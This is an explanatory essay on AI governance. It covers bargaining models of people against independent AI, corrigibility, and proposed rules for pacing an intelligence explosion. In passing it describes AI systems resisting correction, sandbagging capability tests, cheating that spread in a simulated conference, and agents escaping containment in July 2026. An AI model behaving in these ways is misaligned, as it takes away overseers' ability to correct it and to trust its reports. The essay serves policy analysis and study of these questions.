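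Similarly, an American town that refuses a data centre gains little influence over AI development if the company builds in the next county. The makers of the most advanced chips are in a much stronger position because they have few rivals.

Whoever controls a chokepoint may not use it for everyone's benefit. In one example, 5% of the population controls what AI depends on. Even with no alignment, this elite stays better off than before AI until AI's independence reaches 0.92. For everyone else to stay better off, alignment must be 0.81 when independence is only 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. Mohseni admits that the gap comes from assuming that everyone else also has less bargaining power and more to lose. The example still shows that controls on computing power can preserve leverage for some humans while leaving most people with none.

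Comparative advantage is a common reason to expect that people will stay needed. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith argues that people might always have well-paid jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on energy and land for data centres. This shows that people's work could still be worth something to AI, so θ stays below 1. But people still end up worse off if their work adds 5% to AI's output and they need 10% of the resources to live as well as before.

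The decline of working horses is a warning for people. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, tractors and motor vehicles had helped reduce the US horse population by 70% from its peak by 1950, and by 1960 it had fallen by 85%. Horses could still pull things, but their work was often worth less than the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, people own property and vote, which gives them leverage that doesn't depend on their labour.

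### Mitochondria and laws

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted an extremely long time. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that help supply its energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni argues that such partners survive because the stronger one still needs them or because it controls their reproduction. The partnership can end when the need does. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, acquired another way to do the essential work of its mitochondria and then lost them. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* reports that a search of its genetic material found no trace of mitochondrial proteins. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirms the loss in two related species as well and dates it to about 100 million years ago.

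Domesticated animals show the other way to survive. Cattle are numerous because people breed them, but people decide how many there are and how long each animal lives. If people survived on similar terms, they would have no share in the decisions that mattered most to them.

The economist Robin Hanson expects law to provide protection that doesn't exist in nature. If everyone accepts the same laws, people could live on income from what they own even if nobody needs their work. Mohseni replies that people can enforce those laws only while they can penalize AI heavily enough, and that an AI enforcer, like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, protects them only if it is aligned.

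Keeping AI as an obedient tool with no goals of its own doesn't solve the problem either. The other party to the bargain is then whoever controls the tool, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else.

### Barnett's opposing view

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, is more optimistic. He argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) and the discussion below it that as people lose influence, AI will find it easier to harm them but will have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely get in the way of anyone's plans today, but they might if they ran the world's governments.

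People destroy the habitats of wild animals without regarding them as enemies, so being harmless may not protect people from AI. Barnett gives three reasons why people would fare better than the animals. People can negotiate and make agreements. AI systems might want a rule against harming the weak, because each will one day be weaker than its successors. And people might use technology to enhance themselves and keep up. He also thinks AI would create so much wealth that even if it used threats to get better terms, people would be no worse off than if it had never existed. He expects people could at least retire comfortably, though he acknowledges he hasn't fully defended this view.

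The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the terms could keep getting worse, because each year people would have less to offer and conflict would be less risky for AI. The last peaceful deal might be one in which people are "allowed to die painlessly if they don't resist". In Mohseni's terms, Byrnes expects people's disagreement point to fall towards zero, while Barnett expects it to stay near the level they had before AI.

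Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's case. If AI can get everything it wants without taking anything that people have, people can keep their old standard of living even if bargaining fails and the partnership ends. They become poorer if AI also wants their land, energy or materials, even if it only outbids them, as in gradual disempowerment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI will want what people have, and the assumption of insatiable goals matters here too.

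Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that AI won't jump from powerless to unstoppable. For a time it will resemble Microsoft, which is hard to switch off but can't take over the world. People can find and fix problems during that period, as they have with successive language models. OpenAI's shutdown of its training system after the July 2026 break-in fits this description. Mohseni's model also includes such a period, when people still have leverage. But the model doesn't specify how long the period lasts, and an intelligence explosion could make it very short.

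### People who want to be able to correct AI

The comfortable retirement Barnett describes might satisfy people who care only about what they can consume. Mohseni has a separate result for people who also want to be able to correct AI. It bears most directly on shared control, because being able to correct AI means having a share in decisions.

Suppose people give a weight c to control and the rest to consumption, and that no increase in consumption could make up for losing all control. Each unit of control gives them a probability ρ (rho) of correcting the AI, which would stop it from achieving its goal. Let ḡ be the value, between 0 and 1, that the AI would otherwise get from that goal. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power then leaves people better off than before only if

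α ≥ ρḡ / (ρḡ + c)

With c = 0.5 and ḡ = 1, the AI needs an alignment of about 0.17 if people have a 10% chance of correcting it, 0.5 if they have a 50% chance, and 0.67 if they are certain to. Better oversight gives the AI more to lose, so the AI must care more about people to accept that oversight. The requirement doesn't grow with capability, and it applies even if the AI's goals are satiable. An AI willing to let people have all the food and energy they want could still refuse to let them correct it.

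This result assumes that the AI weighs people's control against its own goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design that avoids this trade-off. The AI has five separate objectives in strict order of priority. Deference to people and keeping the off-switch available rank above the task, so no amount of success at the task can justify resisting correction. The paper proves that this works in a simple off-switch game. It also shows that the chance of a violation stays bounded for agents that create further agents, if training instils each objective accurately enough. Getting training to do that is much the same problem as alignment itself, though accepting correction may be easier to teach than caring about human welfare in general.

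### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

The central conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. If AI doesn't need people, can't lose anything by ignoring them and doesn't care about them, it has no reason to leave them resources it could use itself. The mathematics is most useful for showing how soon partnership can fail and who loses first.

These predictions depend on assumptions that Mohseni states but doesn't prove. The most important is that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. If new tasks that only people can do keep appearing, AI might never stop depending on people. The claim that people's threats lose their force holds only if AI's output grows faster than the damage people can do. Near-perfect alignment is necessary only if AI's goals are insatiable. In the part of Mohseni's 16,384 trials where AI was highly independent and powerful and people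 had a lot to lose, the median alignment required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them. The result about misaligned variants holds only if systems spread faster when they keep more resources.

The first assumption is the easiest to check as AI develops. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still depends on people. Anthropic's figure for AI-led research covers only part of this, because an AI system that did all of a lab's research could still need people to mine copper, build chip factories and repair power lines. According to the chokepoint result, those workers would have leverage only if they acted together.

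## Public rules to keep people in charge of an intelligence explosion

A government can set rules for a whole country, unlike a single town that refuses a data centre. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) sets out what governments should prepare. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so the proposed rules would bind some of the authors' employers.

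Some AI pioneers describe an intelligence explosion as an unusually fast series of decisions to train and deploy more capable systems, and ask whether public policy should govern those decisions. Normal policymaking would be too slow, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they also say an explosion is far from certain.

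### Five measures

Governments could place independent auditors inside AI companies, much as American nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants. Officials would then have a source of information other than the company and its AI. But the auditors would struggle to follow what the company's AI agents produce, as its staff already do.

Rules could also require companies to report where and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. This measure addresses who decides more directly than the others do. AI can gain influence over strategy without anyone intending it, as Agent-3 does in *AI 2027*, and regular reports would at least make someone check for this. But Chan and colleagues don't define "high-stakes", and a company could truthfully report that a person chose the next training goal without mentioning that AI had drafted every option.

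A third measure would let companies continue only if they met certain requirements, such as reliable monitoring of their automated research. A company would have to show that it was safe to go on, so it would have to stop if nobody was sure. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the committee had to find a reason to stop.

The remaining two measures are a speed limit on capabilities and an option to shut down particular experiments. A summary of GovAI's paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* pairs the shutdown option with monitoring of high-stakes experiments. People need that monitoring to catch problems in time, since the cheating at Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference spread in less than half an hour. The paper also suggests running some automated research on networks with no outside connection. Shutting down an experiment achieves little if the AI has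 already got out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Chan and colleagues also want governments to use AI themselves so they can respond faster. That would give officials more time to think, but it would also involve AI in the decisions of the people who are supposed to oversee it.

### How a speed limit would work

The paper suggests limiting how far capabilities can rise within a given period, but gives no number and no measure. A rough research note from the previous year, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), is more specific. It proposes a trigger that would work like this:

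1. Every two months, the company estimates how much less computation it needs to train a model to a given level. It also counts gains from better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning.
2. It compares this progress with its pace from 2020 to 2023. If efficiency doubled every year then, three years of progress is an eightfold gain.
3. An eightfold gain within 18 months sets off the alarm. The company pauses at least temporarily while it works out whether AI caused the acceleration, using staff surveys and experiments that compare people working with and without AI.
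4. If AI is a plausible cause, the pause continues until protections are in place. These include security that can keep out a hostile state, monitoring that can stop AI from corrupting its successors, and an outside body that must approve the largest decisions.

The alarm would go off if a year of progress happened in six months and AI was very likely the cause. Forethought sets the alarm at double the old pace because it considers triple the pace very dangerous. Once the alarm went off, the company would work out how fast it could safely advance and commit to going no faster. A separate test covers sudden jumps, which the first alarm would miss. For example, a company might pause if a model could do five out of ten AI research tasks by itself.

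If METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is right, the company may already be close to this trigger. The comparison is loose, because the trigger counts only software gains and uses an older baseline.

Checks every two months would be too infrequent in a real intelligence explosion. If efficiency doubled every week, it would rise about 400-fold between checks. Forethought accepts that faster progress may require more frequent tests.

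It is also unclear what to measure. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how a single measure should weigh making the same AI cheaper against making it more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some tests kept private so that companies can't prepare for them. A company might still train its models to do badly on the tests on purpose. Auditors could fine-tune a model on research tasks to reveal its real ability, and use AI to search the company's records for signs of such training.

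In Forethought's version, the company does most of the measuring itself. The AI Futures Project would give the job to outside auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. Their independence would matter, since Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds.

Because capability is hard to measure, the AI Futures Project also proposes rules that slow progress in other ways. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each rule.

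| Rule | Example | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which model does the research |
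| Risk cap | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The rule about older models would probably help human deliberation the most. If a model has to wait nine months before it can work on its successor, the generation time can't fall below nine months, so by Ord's theorem growth can't be singular. The public could also use each model before it began to do AI research, which would give outsiders months to discover its faults. In the meantime, people could still improve AI by themselves, and companies could still add chips.

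The risk cap follows the actual danger most closely but is the hardest to judge. If three companies each took a 1% risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project calls its threshold enormously high, and proposes it only because it thinks full speed could be much worse.

### What waiting costs in a race

A company that waits for human judgment can lose its lead to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the same game that Salib and Goldstein use to describe the relationship between people and AI.

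The size of the lead determines how long people can deliberate. The AI Futures Project thinks America is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If each round of self-improvement included a 20-day human review, and each day of review shortened the lead by a day, 18 rounds would use up that year.

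The timing of the delay also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that follows safety rules while its rival keeps racing. In the model, a risk cap and a rule about older models both make the leader safer but the world more dangerous, because they slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when the rival can catch up using very capable but less safe systems. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. That is a good reason if the rival has slowed down too, but a weaker one if it hasn't.

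Gan's paper on risk ceilings shows that a government may be unable to keep a promise both to cap the danger and to stay ahead. In its main example, the last model before the end of the takeoff would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Removing that danger would take about 17 months even if every chip did safety research, and a rival would catch up if the whole takeoff lasted more than 30 months. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both limits, and people would have to choose between more danger and a lost lead. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so a government would have to make both promises without knowing whether it could keep them.

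### Verified pauses

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement calls for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and that the signatories disagree with one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

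The companies have since partly done this. On September 12, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January and was experimenting with speed limits of its own. But Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) finds that the two companies agree on measuring progress and not on where the limit should be. Setting that limit is the strategic decision and the hardest part, and it remains unresolved.

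Anthropic had set out its conditions for a longer pause in June:

- Several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.
- The agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic thinks that a company could pause immediately on its own, but that this would mostly change which company was ahead. It doesn't say who should settle disputes, though whoever settled them would have much of the power to decide when development resumed.

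Verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and AI chips have many legitimate uses. Research that needs few chips is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests using whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. Anthropic points out that building the trust and inspection systems for earlier arms treaties took decades, and that there won't be that much time for AI.

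Even a pause that everyone observes may get harder to keep up. Gan's paper on agreements assumes that countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can catch up. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheats at the start, but less than six if it cheats after two years. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter it. In the main example, the monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling the price rules out a deal from the start.

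These dates depend on invented payoffs for each country, but the mechanism suggests that a long pause should also limit new chips. This matters for the AI Futures Project's own plan, in which America and China pause for five years starting in 2035.

Some observers doubt Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public days before its call for a pause, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The proposal could still be sound even if Anthropic has a commercial reason for making it. The company's willingness to accept inspectors would be better evidence of its sincerity than its statements.

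### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way to restrain a rival without its agreement. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would sabotage the attempt, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the great powers' position. They suggest that states make it more stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

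Deterrence has the advantage of requiring no trust, but it works only if states can see what they are supposed to deter. Forethought observes that laboratories can now rule out extremely fast progress by a rival because they know roughly how many chips it has. A software explosion would remove this reassurance, so a state might fail to notice a real explosion, or attack a rival over an imaginary one.

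Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt a rival to strike first, the same danger Goldstein describes between people and AI. They want governments to decide in advance whether and how they would respond, and to rehearse with war games. Gan also cites earlier work finding that technological advances can make deterrence temporary, for instance if a state learns to protect or hide its data centres.

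Deterrence would also give people a crude form of control. A foreign government could stop a project by attacking it, but it couldn't choose what the next model was for or check whether that model was safe. And officials might have only days to decide whether to attack, with AI supplying much of the intelligence they relied on.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have both said that people must keep control over one major decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima in November 2024, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

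Two years later, President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

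The nuclear promise was relatively easy to make. Launching a nuclear weapon is a single, recognisable decision, and neither president had much reason to hand it to a machine. In AI research, thousands of small decisions add up to a large one, and keeping people involved slows the work down. The promise also doesn't guarantee that people will decide well. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system would be formally in control but have little time to judge whether the warning was right.

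A comparable promise for AI research would have to list a few decisions that only people may make. These could include starting to train a successor and removing a shutdown mechanism. No government has made such a promise, and Chan and colleagues don't propose a list of these decisions.

### What is law and what is only proposed

Little of this is law so far. California and New York passed safety laws for the most capable AI in 2025, and the European Union has a code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under its AI Act. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify what companies must measure. In a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws urged the laboratories to agree on their own pacing framework, which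 suggests that those laws don't already set the pace.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| State safety laws and the EU code | Adopted, with gaps on AI research inside companies |
| Publishing automation figures, giving METR access | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's delay and internal speed limits | Voluntary |
| Compulsory embedded auditors and reports on high-stakes decisions | Proposed |
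| Legal speed limits and shutdown powers for AI research | Proposed |
| Verified international pause | Proposed |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Joint political statement, not a treaty |
| Human involvement in other military decisions | Reported by one side, no published text |

The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation, although some versions of this requirement may need Congress to act. A company can reverse a voluntary measure at any time, and is most likely to do so when a rival is catching up. Forethought's speed limit has an exception for a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, so if two companies each considered the other less cautious, neither would slow down.

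### How such rules could do harm

A government that can halt AI research can also abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. The risk cap would be the easiest rule to abuse, because it would be hard to prove that an assessor was biased. Minimum shares of computing power would apply equally to everyone and leave less to judgment. Although the risk cap tracks the danger from AI most closely, its potential for abuse is a reason to begin with cruder rules.

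Slower progress could also delay new medicines and other benefits. Fist and Khan, two policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, reply in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that limiting automated AI research need not slow invention overall. Companies could move their chips and staff into applying existing AI, or into defences against its misuse. They worry more about what frightened politicians would do without a plan, and give a proposed ban on data centres as an example. They therefore want governments to work out in advance which kinds of research are dangerous, and at what level.

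This reply depends on companies having other profitable uses for the chips, which seems plausible while demand for AI is high. It applies less to benefits that only a more capable system could provide.

A pause could also lead to a faster explosion later. In Gan's models, computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that started a year late could follow its original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If the rules then collapsed, it could use the rest to go much faster. The AI Futures Project calls such spare computing power "dry tinder". For international agreements, it proposes a mechanism to destroy chips on both sides if the deal breaks down. Gan proposes using the spare chips for safety research as long as the rules hold.

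The AI Futures Project argues that even if China ignores any American limit, as many people expect, a slower America would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, and America could speed up again if China came close. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so China might soon steal any capabilities America gained by racing ahead. Using a slowdown to improve security could even lengthen America's lead. But slowing down works only if somebody notices in time that China is catching up, which again requires reliable measurements.

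Those measurements may come to depend on AI. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI could help with the audits or even carry them out, partly because a company can wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards to protect its secrets. An AI auditor would also be much faster than a human one. But if AI measured the progress, estimated the risk and reported that all was well, people would still have the legal power to stop but no independent evidence that they should.
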